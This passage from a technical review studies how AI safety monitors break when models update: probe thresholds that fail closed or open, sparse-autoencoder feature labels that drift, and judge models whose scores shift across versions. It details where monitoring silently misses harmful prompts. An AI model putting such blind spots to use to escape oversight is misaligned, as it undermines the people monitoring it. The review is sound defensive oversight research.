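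| Llama-3-8B to Instruct | WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 0.696 | 0.798 | +0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B to Instruct | Aegis | 2.2 | 0.411 | 0.535 | +0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Instruct | Aegis | 1.6 | 0.371 | 0.427 | +0.004 |
| OLMo-2-7B to Instruct | Aegis | 3.1 | 0.380 | 0.570 | +0.004 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | Aegis | 3.2 | 0.420 | 0.570 | 0.000 |
| **Second phase** | | | | | |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.055 | 0.738 | 0.365 | −0.004 |
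| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1 | WildGuardMix | 2.3 | 0.773 | 0.839 | −0.001 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5 | WildGuardMix | 1.03 | 0.743 | 0.697 | −0.004 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | WildGuardMix | 1.2 | 0.732 | 0.741 | −0.001 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to fine-tuned | WildGuardMix | 5.9 | 0.710 | 0.898 | +0.003 |
| OLMo-2-7B, fine-tuned to preference-trained | WildGuardMix | 1.05 | 0.829 | 0.837 | 0.000 |
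| OLMo-2-7B, preference-trained to final | WildGuardMix | 1.06 | 0.831 | 0.835 | 0.000 |
| Tulu-3-8B, fine-tuned to preference-trained | WildGuardMix | 0.78 | 0.825 | 0.778 | −0.001 |
| Tulu-3-8B, preference-trained to final | WildGuardMix | 0.91 | 0.828 | 0.814 | 0.000 |

The monitor failed closed in eight of the nine first-phase cells and two of the nine second-phase cells, and failed open in one. The largest rise in the false-positive rate was from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The multiple in the table is 17.4 rather than 15 because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts.) AUROC moved by at most 0.0058, so none of the 18 cells meets Duan's criteria for a stale probe.

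Detection also rose in all ten cells that failed closed, as expected when harmful and benign scores rise together against a fixed threshold.

Two controls make other explanations less likely. When Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral weights on a different type of graphics processor, the rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value at every layer. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network gave similar results, with the rate at least doubling in seven of the nine first-phase cells.

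The smaller rises deserve more caution. Shire and Kim chose the factor of two after they had seen the first scores of the first phase, and for four of the ten cells that failed closed the range across random splits includes 2. A 1% threshold is also hard to set precisely. By Berlin's planning rule, pinning down a false-positive rate $p$ to within a relative error $r$ takes about

$$n\approx\frac{4}{r^2p}$$

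benign cases. For a 1% rate and an error of 25%, that is 6,400 cases. The first phase used 1,000, which leaves an error of about 63% either way before any update. Shire and Kim tested whether each frozen threshold missed its target by clearly more than it already did on the old model. Of the seven updates tested on Aegis, only the Mistral and Gemma ones passed this test at the 1% target. At a 5% target, where the threshold rests on more prompts, six of the seven did.

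Loosening the target to 5% also made the multiples smaller, and only five of the 18 cells still failed closed. Most of the drop in that count comes from cells near the cut-off, whose multiples fell from between 2.1 and 3.2 at 1% to between 1.6 and 1.8 at 5%. The test against the old model's own error showed more damage at 5%, so the lower count doesn't mean a looser threshold is safer.

### Why the two phases are not comparable

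Several things changed at once between the phases, so the table does not establish that turning a base model into a chat model breaks thresholds while later updates mostly leave them alone.

The two phases differed in several ways, any of which could contribute to the gap between eight failures and three. All first-phase updates started from a base model, and six of the seven led to an Instruct version. The models received raw prompts, and the probe used activations averaged over all tokens. In the second phase, nearly all the models were already instruction-tuned. They received each prompt inside their own chat template, and the probe used activations averaged over the user's message only. The second phase also used only WildGuardMix and set thresholds on 5,000 benign prompts instead of 1,000. Shire and Kim wrote down the rule for selecting second-phase updates beforehand, but no written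 rule survives for the first phase.

In both second-phase cells that failed closed, the text entering the model changed along with its weights, so the weight changes alone may not explain the failures. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a default system message that its predecessor lacks, and the OLMo-2 update goes from raw text to a chat template. When Shire and Kim repeated the phase with probes that read only the last position of the templated prompt, no cell failed closed. The Llama and Qwen updates failed open, and OLMo-2 stayed within the cut-offs. These probes used newly selected layers and settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reading position, but it shows that the direction of the failure can depend on how a developer builds the probe.

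Some better evidence suggests that the kind of training matters. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one base model, Mistral-7B v0.1, on different data while holding the probe and test prompts fixed. After training on Alpaca, a general instruction set, the false-positive rate was typically off its target by a factor of about 1.5, averaged across layers. After the same amount of training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety set, it was off by a factor of between 5 and 10. The error was already at its largest after 25 training steps.

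One possible reason, Shire and Kim suggest, is that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side of activation space that the probe classifies as harmful. Each result comes from a single training run. A second safety dataset gave similar results, although some of its conversations contained test prompts. If the pattern holds elsewhere, old thresholds are especially unreliable after safety training.

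### An update that halved detection

The update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 was the only case that failed open. At the frozen threshold, the probe caught 73.8% of harmful prompts before the update and 36.5% after. Its false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its previous value. AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.9776 to 0.9733.

A team watching only AUROC would have seen it fall by 0.0043 in this case, by 0.0058 in the Mistral cell where false alarms rose fifteenfold, and by 0.0040 after the Qwen2 update, which hardly changed the false-positive rate. The first two are opposite failures, but AUROC alone cannot distinguish them from each other or from the Qwen2 update.

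The monitor also failed open when the target was 5% and when the probe read only the last position. On XSTest, the probe flagged safe prompts about a quarter as often as before, and the share of unsafe prompts it flagged fell from 47% to 16%. The input text was identical before and after, so formatting did not cause these changes.

Besides the weights, the update changed two settings, which control how the model encodes each token's position and how far back it can attend. The base models of the same two versions differ in the same settings, but their false-positive rate changed only by a factor of 1.01. This makes the settings a less likely explanation, though the base-model test used raw text and the other prompt set. Nobody has established the cause, and one cell out of 18 is too little data for a usable estimate of how often updates fail open.

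### A shift and a stretch

Shire and Kim then asked how simple the change in the benign scores is. Their two-moment model describes it with two numbers, a shift in the mean and a change in the spread. If $f_{\text{pre}}(x)$ is the score of benign prompt $x$ before the update, the modelled score afterwards is

$$\tilde f(x)=\mu_1+\bigl(f_{\text{pre}}(x)-\mu_0\bigr)\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the same quantities after it. Counting how many modelled scores reach the threshold gives a modelled false-positive rate. With the numbers from the earlier example, a prompt that scored 1.7 now scores 0.5 + 1.7 × 1.1 = 2.37 and becomes a false alarm. The model doesn't assume a bell curve. It takes the old scores in whatever shape they had, then moves and stretches them.

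Shire and Kim tested the model on seven layers for each of the nine second-phase updates, 63 cells in all, and recorded their predictions before any evaluation score from that phase existed. The predicted change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90% of the cells, compared with 73% for a version of the model that included only the shift.

Many of those cells had barely changed, so they were easy to fit. Among the 22 where the rate had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model was within that factor in 77% and the shift-only version in 41%. The first phase had 120 such cells, and there the figures were 86% and 27%. A developer who corrects only for a change in the average and ignores the spread will therefore often miss the target.

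The fitted model explains the change but does not forecast it, because its $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ come from running the updated model on the same benign prompts whose false-positive rate it reproduces. Anyone who has those scores can count the false alarms directly. The fit does show that the benign scores mostly shifted and stretched, rather than reshuffling which benign prompts score high. This is why a check that needs only the mean and spread of scores on stored benign prompts finds most of these failures, and why a new threshold can bring the false-positive rate back to its target.

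### What each failure costs

Suppose one prompt in a thousand is harmful, and a company screens a million prompts with the probe from the worst cell that failed closed. Before the update, the probe catches 396 of the 1,000 harmful prompts and raises about 10,100 false alarms, so a reviewer finds one real case in every 26 flags. After the update, it catches 791 but raises about 151,000 false alarms, so the reviewer finds one real case in every 192 flags. If a second classifier that needs more compute examines everything the probe flags, its workload grows more than fourteenfold.

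Much of this harm falls on users with legitimate requests. When Shire and Kim tested the same Mistral update on XSTest's safe prompts, the share that the probe flagged at a middle layer rose from 5% to 48%. Tsatsos's probes kept their AUROC across updates, but on a prompt set outside their training data they flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sound harmful. Those probes used a default threshold rather than one set for a target rate.

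Long tasks make the problem worse. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out that a monitor has many chances to raise an alarm while an AI agent works on one task, so the false-positive rate per step understates the share of harmless tasks interrupted by false alarms. For harmless 20-step tasks with independent errors, a 1% rate per step interrupts 18% of tasks, and a 4.8% rate interrupts 63%.

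When a monitor fails open, it lets more harm through but gives its reviewers less work. With the same million prompts and the figures from the Mistral v0.2 update, the number of harmful prompts that pass unflagged rises from 262 to 635. The monitor looks better to the team reading the flags, because false alarms fall from about 10,000 to about 550 and the share of flags that are real rises from 7% to 40%. The sudden drop in flags might prompt someone to investigate, but it could also mean that fewer people are attempting misuse. Running the old benign prompts through the new model would show that the monitor had changed, because their false-positive rate would be about 0.05% instead of 1%.

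## Feature labels that stop fitting their features

A model update can make a labelled feature unreliable in the same ways that it affects a probe. A labelled feature also depends on an autoencoder and a label, and either can change even when the model does not.

### How a feature gets its reading and its label

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an activation vector $h$ into a vector of feature readings $z$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector from them. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the two steps as

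$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Their main autoencoders have 16,384 features for the small language model GPT-2, whose activations have 768 coordinates. The function $\sigma$ sets nearly all readings to zero. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest readings, while a JumpReLU autoencoder keeps each reading that exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. Training minimises $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$, so the few features with nonzero readings must together reconstruct $h$.

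Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when feature $i$ fires, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction the feature adds to the rebuilt vector. A monitor needs only the encoder's reading, which is much like a probe's score except that nobody chose beforehand what it should detect. Someone has to work that out afterwards.

A language model usually writes a feature's label by summarising the passages on which the feature is most active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used up to ten of the strongest passages for each feature, plus five from each quarter of its activation range, and asked for a one-sentence summary.

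A feature's label can stop fitting for three reasons. An update to the model can change the activations that a frozen encoder reads. A developer can retrain the autoencoder, after which feature 4,021 may be a different feature. A developer can also change the labelling model or the example passages, which may give an unchanged feature a new label.

### A frozen autoencoder on a quantized model

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested how well features survive when only the precision of the model's weights changes. The study used round-to-nearest quantization, which rounds each weight to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid set for its group of weights. If the largest weight in a group is 0.62, a 6-bit grid has points 0.02 apart, so a weight of 0.033 becomes 0.04. An 8-bit grid has points about 0.005 apart, so the same weight becomes 0.034.

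Duan ran the same 500,000 tokens through the original and the rounded Gemma-2-2B and encoded both sets of activations with the same autoencoder. The analysis covered the 7,144 "active" features, which fired on more than 0.1% of tokens in the original model. For each feature, Duan calculated the correlation between its activations in the two models across all tokens. A feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9, was "degraded" between 0.5 and 0.9, and was "damaged" below 0.5. The last column of the table gives the survival rate for a much smaller model, Pythia-70M.

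| Bits | Change in perplexity, Gemma | Survived | Degraded | Damaged | Survived, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | 98.3% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | 86.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | 62.4% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | 38.0% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | 14.5% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Rounding Gemma to 7 bits improved its perplexity but degraded 18.7% of its active features. A team that approved the rounded model on perplexity alone would have missed the degradation.

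The original model's perplexity was 459, or 46 when Duan let each prediction draw on more of the preceding text, and both values are high for a model of this size. The improvement at 7 bits appeared with both methods and in five resamplings of the text, but it may still be a quirk of a set-up in which even the original model predicted poorly. The feature readings come from the same set-up as the figure of 459, so that set-up may have affected them too.

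The survival rate also depends on the layer and the cut-off. On Pythia at 6 bits, 62.4% of features survived at layer 4, compared with 99.95% at layer 2. Lowering the cut-off at layer 4 from 0.9 to 0.8 raises survival to 80%. Most of the features that fail at 6 bits are blurred versions of the originals, so their labels probably still fit roughly.

At 8 bits, these results agree with Duan's probe benchmark, in which quantization rarely did harm. The benchmark also included 4-bit formats, but in these results only 12.4% of Gemma's features survived at 4 bits. Part of the difference is the rounding method. These results used round-to-nearest, the simplest method, while the benchmark used methods such as GPTQ and AWQ, which are designed to reduce the error.

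The benchmark's test is also easier to satisfy than the feature study's. The benchmark measures whether a probe still ranks harmful texts above benign ones, while the feature study measures whether a reading follows its old value from token to token. Suppose a monitor's scores form two bell curves, with the harmful mean three standard deviations above the benign one, so that AUROC is 0.983. If rounding adds enough random noise that the new scores correlate with the old ones at only 0.85 within each class, the separation shrinks to 0.85 × 3 = 2.55 standard deviations and AUROC falls to 0.964. By the feature study's standard, this reading would be degraded, but the AUROC loss of 0.019 is well short of the benchmark's 0.05 threshold for a big drop.

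Quantization adds noise, which does more harm to features that activate weakly. At 6 bits, 5% of Gemma's features survived in the quarter with the lowest peak activation, compared with 92% in the quarter with the highest. Four simple statistics from the original model, such as how often a feature fires and how strongly, predicted with an AUROC of 0.97 which features would survive. A developer can therefore estimate which labelled features are at risk before quantizing the model.

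### Reading a fine-tuned model through the old autoencoder

Several studies deliberately apply an old autoencoder to a changed model to see what training did. *From Weights to Features* (2026) calls the frozen autoencoder a "fixed coordinate system" for measuring changes to the model. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) states the assumption behind this approach, which is that because the autoencoder's weights never change, any change in its output must reflect a genuine change in the model's representations.

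Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared each result with the original model on the same texts. After training on a logical-reasoning dataset, the raw activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the original ones, but the autoencoder's feature readings had a similarity of only 0.557. After safety training on harmful requests, the similarities were 0.980 and 0.707. Chopra concludes that the autoencoder reveals changes that are hidden in the raw activations.

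The contrast is less striking than it looks. A cosine of 0.96 means the vector has turned by 16°, and the part of the new vector perpendicular to the old one is 28% as long as the whole. This perpendicular part could easily outweigh the contribution of a single feature. The encoder's cut-off can also magnify small changes. If a feature has a threshold of 1.0 and its value before the cut-off falls from 1.10 to 0.95, its reading drops from 1.10 to zero. In a TopK autoencoder, a feature's reading can also drop to zero because another feature has become stronger and displaced it from the top $k$.

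Chopra is right that the change originates in the model, because nothing else differs, but this doesn't show that the concept named in the label has changed. The readout drift that breaks probes could also halve the reading of a feature labelled "refusal". The model would still represent refusal as strongly as before, but along a direction that the old encoder row only partly detects.

In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a related assumption, based on earlier work on Gemma, that a feature usually still represents a similar concept after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematical problems and found that 100 features accounted for 25% of the total change in readings. When they set the most-changed features to zero, accuracy on a mathematics test dropped rapidly, while removing random features had little effect. This is good evidence that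 the changed features matter for mathematics, but it doesn't show that each one's label still fits, since a feature could start responding to something different within mathematics and still be useful for it.

A quick partial check is to test whether the old autoencoder can still reconstruct the new activations. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that, for an image-and-text model, the old autoencoder left at most 25% of the variance unexplained, but training had penalised large changes to the model. Poor reconstruction is a clear warning that the labels may no longer apply, while good reconstruction is weaker evidence that they still do, because it measures all the features together.

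Two studies of pruning, which shrinks a model by setting some of its weights to zero, suggest that an overall score can miss many changes to individual features. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half of the weights in the pruned parts of Gemma-2-2B. The old autoencoder performed almost as well on the pruned model as one trained on it from scratch. Duan removed only 16% of the weights and found that 39% of active features survived. Gupte and colleagues used a different pruning method, which also considers how strongly the model uses each weight. But their scores covered the autoencoder as a whole, so many individual features could have degraded without changing the scores much.

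An overseer can use the old autoencoder without trusting its labels. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) runs the model on 115 neutral prompts at each checkpoint and records how far its 256 feature readings have moved from their starting values. It then fits a regression to predict, from these changes, how much misaligned behaviour the checkpoint shows in a separate test. The labels can be wrong as long as the changes predict behaviour. The study uses the autoencoder as a baseline for another method. Such a regression still needs retesting on kinds of training it has not seen.

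### A retrained autoencoder

A team whose autoencoder no longer fits the updated model may train a new one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how many of the old features a new autoencoder would find even if the model stayed the same. They trained pairs of autoencoders on identical data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights.

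The order of features in an autoencoder is arbitrary, so the researchers first had to match features between the two autoencoders. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, and ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both runs paired it with the same counterpart and both similarities were at least 0.7. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared.

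Later studies used more seeds to measure how reliably each feature reappears. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders and called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three at each setting and called a feature stable only if it had a match in both of the others. In the table, $k$ is the number of features that may be active at once.

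| Study | Model | Features | $k$ | Shared or stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 32 | 62% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 64 | 52% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 80 | 50% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 64 | 64% |
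| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 128 | 56% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 256 | 3.4% |

The percentages aren't comparable between studies because the matching rules differ, but within each study, features were less likely to recur when more were allowed to be active. The sharp drop in stability at $k=256$ is partly a training failure, since only 21% of the features in that autoencoder fired often enough to analyse, but even of those, only about 16% were stable. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap in larger dictionaries. In Gerasimov's comparison, an older design that uses a penalty instead of a fixed $k$ produced features that were 76% to 81% stable, although it rebuilt the activations less accurately.

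Longer training helps up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of features that hardly ever reappeared fell at first, then levelled off and was still near 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features had a close match in the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. The autoencoder rebuilt activations nearly as well as the reference much earlier, so reconstruction quality is weak evidence of whether individual features have settled.

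Gerasimov and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. When several features lie in one plane, many different sets of directions in that plane can rebuild the same activations almost equally well. The random seed determines which set the autoencoder learns, but the plane is the same in every run. In their data, features that rarely reappeared did lie in such shared subspaces, and they tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them hardly affected the rebuilt activations. The more abstract features that a safety team would want to monitor may therefore be among the more stable ones, though no one has tested safety features specifically.

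A feature with a good label may still not reappear when training is repeated with another seed. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted its activations well, with a score of 0.865, but its counterpart under the other seed responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words.

Sometimes a feature keeps its number but changes meaning, which is more dangerous for software that looks features up by number. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, feature 2,782 in the autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions. The matching procedure paired it with feature 2,782 in the reference autoencoder, whose label describes mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. The two features' directions had an average similarity below 0.2. Both autoencoders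 probably started from the same initial weights, since the numbers would otherwise be very unlikely to match. A dashboard that kept the reference label for feature 2,782 would have shown the wrong description without reporting an error.

A developer who wants to carry labels over must therefore match the features again, and comparing decoder directions is not enough. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained autoencoders on a toy model whose true features are known. Even in a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of 22 features with a near-perfect directional match never fired when the true feature was present, and in a poorly trained one, 17 of 22 never fired. The decoder had learned the right direction, but the encoder, which a monitor relies on, did not respond to the true feature.

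Comparing when features fire is a more direct test. Lim and colleagues ran the same text through both autoencoders and found that the readings of matched stable features had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match. The same test would suit an updated model, but the overlap might well be lower because these experiments all kept the language model fixed.

### How reliable the labels are

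Labels can be poor even before anything changes. Paulo and Belrose had a language model predict, from the label alone, whether a feature was active in a passage. The average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. *DECODE* (2026) describes feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but doesn't fire on some examples of it because another feature fires instead. Testing one feature at a time can miss this failure.

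Many labels are also too vague to identify a feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 hand-labelled features and found only 235 different labels. One of them, "plural nouns", covered 101 features. If a retrained autoencoder replaced one of these features with another, the label would still look correct.

A high label score shows only that the label describes when the feature fires. It doesn't prove that the feature reflects anything the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, and the labels could still score highly. In a related test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of the autoencoder at random values and found results within about 5% of full training on probing and editing tests.

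*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) provides the closest evidence on what happens when a different model writes the labels. Meng, Guo and colleagues trained a language model to describe a feature from its decoder direction, without showing it any example passages. They compared its labels with those in Neuronpedia, a public database, after filtering out poor entries. Their best version agreed with the existing label for 52% to 81% of features, depending on the test set.

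A new labelling method can reword or reinterpret many labels even when the features haven't changed. Some of these disagreements are not errors. For example, Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new method labels it "forever". The feature's strongest activations are all on the word "forever", so the narrower label is arguably better, but a reviewer who searched the labels for "eternal" would no longer find the feature. This experiment changed the whole method, including the evidence the labeller sees. There seems to be no published test of replacing only the labelling model with a newer version.

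### Retesting a label

A label makes a prediction about which texts will activate the feature, and a developer can test that prediction before and after an update.

1. Collect fresh texts that played no part in writing the label.
2. Run them through the old model and autoencoder, and pick passages on which the feature is active and passages on which it is not. Paulo and Belrose used 100 of each.
3. Give a second language model the label and each passage, but not the activations, and have it predict whether the feature is active. Store the predictions.
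4. Run the same passages through the updated model and record where the feature is active now.
5. Compare the stored predictions with both sets of activations.

The stored predictions depend only on the label and the passages, so they can be reused without running the second language model on these passages again. A change in that model therefore can't affect the comparison.

Suppose the label predicts activity for 86 of the 100 active passages and 10 of the 100 inactive ones. Its accuracy is then 86% on the active passages and 90% on the inactive ones, an average of 88%. After the update, the feature is active on 80 of the same 200 passages and inactive on 120. The stored predictions are right for 50 of the 80 and 74 of the 120, so the average accuracy drops to 62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With 100 passages of each kind, the standard error of the original 88% is about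 2 percentage points, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Test passages selected with the old model may not include new contexts in which the feature now fires, so the developer should draw a second sample using the updated model's activations. Detecting vague labels requires harder examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds passages on which the feature is silent but a feature with a similar direction fires. A label such as "plural nouns" would do badly on these if the similar feature also responds to plurals. The study also has two language models label features and test each other's labels, so that neither tests its own.

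The result also helps check the assumption behind the fine-tuning studies. If the label still predicts where the feature fires, but the feature now fires more strongly or more often on the same texts, a change in the model is the more likely explanation. If the label no longer predicts where the feature fires, the reading shouldn't keep the old label. The test is less useful for a label such as "evaluation awareness", because a reader can judge whether a passage looks like a test but not whether the model represents it as one.

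No published study appears to have followed a deployed feature monitor through an update to the model it monitors. The experiments on quantization, fine-tuning and retraining each cover one part of that process, and most use general-purpose features and open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They show that labels can fail unnoticed, but not how often this happens to the features companies use for oversight.

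## Judge models replaced by newer versions

A judge model's readings can change when its owner replaces it with a newer release and keeps the old prompt and threshold, even though a judge, unlike a probe, isn't tied to the monitored system's weights. Tests on fixed sets of cases give little reason to rely on the newer judge being somewhat stricter or otherwise better, though many teams expect both.

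### Criteria, offset and scale

Zhang and Yang write the score that version $v$ of a judge gives to case $x$ as

$$s_v(x)=g_v\bigl(w_v^\top z(x)+b_v\bigr)$$

Here $z(x)$ is a list of assessments, one for each criterion, such as a research proposal's soundness or novelty. The weights $w_v$ set how much each criterion counts, $b_v$ is an offset, and the increasing function $g_v$ turns the result into a reported score. The formula resembles a probe's, but a judge's $w_v$ can't be read from a file.

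Suppose an old judge weights soundness and novelty equally, adds no offset and reports the result unchanged. The last three columns of the table show what three different updates would do to its scores for five proposals.

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old judge | Moved origin | Changed order | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7.4 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6.4 | 7 |
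| C | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7.2 | 7 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4.4 | 7 |
| E | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.6 | 7 |
| **Average** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

A moved origin changes only the offset. Here, every score rises by one point and the order stays the same, but with the pass mark fixed at 6, four proposals now pass instead of three.

In the changed-order column, the weights have become 0.2 for soundness and 0.8 for novelty. C overtakes B and E overtakes D, so a funder who picks the top two gets A and C instead of A and B. The average doesn't change. Eight of the ten pairs keep their order and two reverse, so Kendall's τ (the share of pairs kept minus the share reversed) is 0.6.

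B and C trade places because the weights changed. B scores 4 points higher than C in soundness and 2 points lower in novelty. The difference between their overall scores was 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 under the old weights, which put B ahead, and is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.8 under the new ones, which put C ahead. If the new weights were a multiple of the old ones, no pair could reverse. Otherwise, a varied enough set of cases will contain pairs that do. A table converting old scores to new ones can't correct for this, because proposals with the same old score can get different new scores. For example, a sixth proposal with 6 on both criteria would get a 6 from the old judge, as C did, but the new judge would give it 6 and C 7.2.

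Lost resolution means that $g_v$ has become almost flat. In the last column, it maps the old scores to values between 6.8 and 7.2, and rounding to whole numbers makes them all 7. The average rises by one point, as it does when the origin moves, but the scores no longer distinguish one item from another.

The assessments $z(x)$ are hidden inside the model, so we can't measure the weights by experiment. We can only look for the pattern that each failure would leave in the scores, and a real update may combine several failures.

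### Three version changes on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang tested real judges on 348 proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions, for which they had human reviewers' soundness scores and verified defects. A reference set of 48 contained 12 clean proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones, and the other 300 formed the pool. They fixed the exact weights of each open-weight judge and registered the analysis for each stage before collecting that stage's scores. They made 14,882 judge calls, including those for follow-up tests.

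The older and newer judges were Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. In the table, changes in the average score are in standard deviations, and a plus sign means the newer judge was more lenient. Separation is the gap between the average scores of the clean and flawed proposals, divided by the spread within each group.

| Version change | Average, reference set | Average, pool | Separation |
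|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | +0.31 | +0.33 | 1.88 to 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | −0.30 | −0.11 | 1.00 to 3.92 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | +0.65 | +0.45 | 0.73 to 0.24 |

Qwen's change between versions comes closest to a constant offset in scores. The shift was nearly the same on both sets of proposals, and the newer version was more lenient with weak, middling and strong proposals alike.

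Gemma's average score on the pool hardly changed, and the interval for the change includes zero. But Gemma 4 was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.43 on the third they had rated highest. Very little of this is explained by Gemma 4 spreading its scores out more, which would produce the same reversal without changing the order of any pair. The best straight-line conversion from old scores to new removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

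The newer Mistral-Small gave 93% of the pool a single score. Zhang and Yang traced the failure to the last step, where the judge converts its assessment into a score. When they asked only for a list of defects, the new version listed an average of 8.75 for flawed proposals and 8.0 for clean ones, while its predecessor listed 11.7 for flawed proposals and 12.5 for clean ones. The new version could therefore still detect some difference between flawed and clean proposals, but its scores no longer reflected it.

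Changing the new judge's temperature didn't help. At each of three settings, between 88% and 90% of its scores for the reference set were identical. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reduced this share to between 50% and 73%, but the scores still varied at least 42% less than the old judge's. The same rewording hardly affected the old judge. A prompt that works well with one judge model could therefore fail with its replacement.

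### How much would have changed anyway

A judge's scores vary from run to run, so two versions will disagree about some rankings even if nothing important has changed. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) had three judge models choose the best of five answers and repeated this 100 times, changing only the random seed. Agreement between the judges ranged from 0.17 to 1.00 across the repeats, although the middle half stayed between 0.40 and 0.47.

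Zhang and Yang therefore ran every judge over the pool a second time. The table compares each version with its own second run and with its counterpart. "Top 30% replaced" is the share of the best-scoring 30% of proposals that falls outside the top 30% in the other run.

| | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ, old version repeated | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Kendall's τ, new version repeated | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
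| Kendall's τ, old against new | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Top 30% replaced, old version repeated | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Top 30% replaced, new version repeated | 29% | 11% | 3% |
| Top 30% replaced, old against new | 38% | 52% | 34% |

Updating the Qwen judge replaced 38% of the selected proposals, but rerunning either version replaces 24% to 29%, so about two thirds of the turnover is noise that existed before the update. For Gemma, noise accounts for about a third. Zhang and Yang also measured each proposal's shift twice, and the two measurements correlated at 0.81 for Gemma and 0.25 for Qwen. Gemma's reordering is therefore a stable property of the update, while much of Qwen's would change if the measurement were repeated.

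The Mistral figures need the most care. Zhang and Yang's headline result is that the update replaced 59% of the top 30%, not far below the 70% expected from a random selection, but the like-for-like comparison in the table gives 34%. The two figures probably differ so much because nearly all scores are tied, so the tie-breaking rule determines most of the selection. This also explains the 3%, since the same rule breaks the same ties the same way each time. The old Mistral judge was already poor, with a τ of only 0.34 against itself. The evidence for a collapse is therefore the 93% of identical scores, and the turnover adds little.

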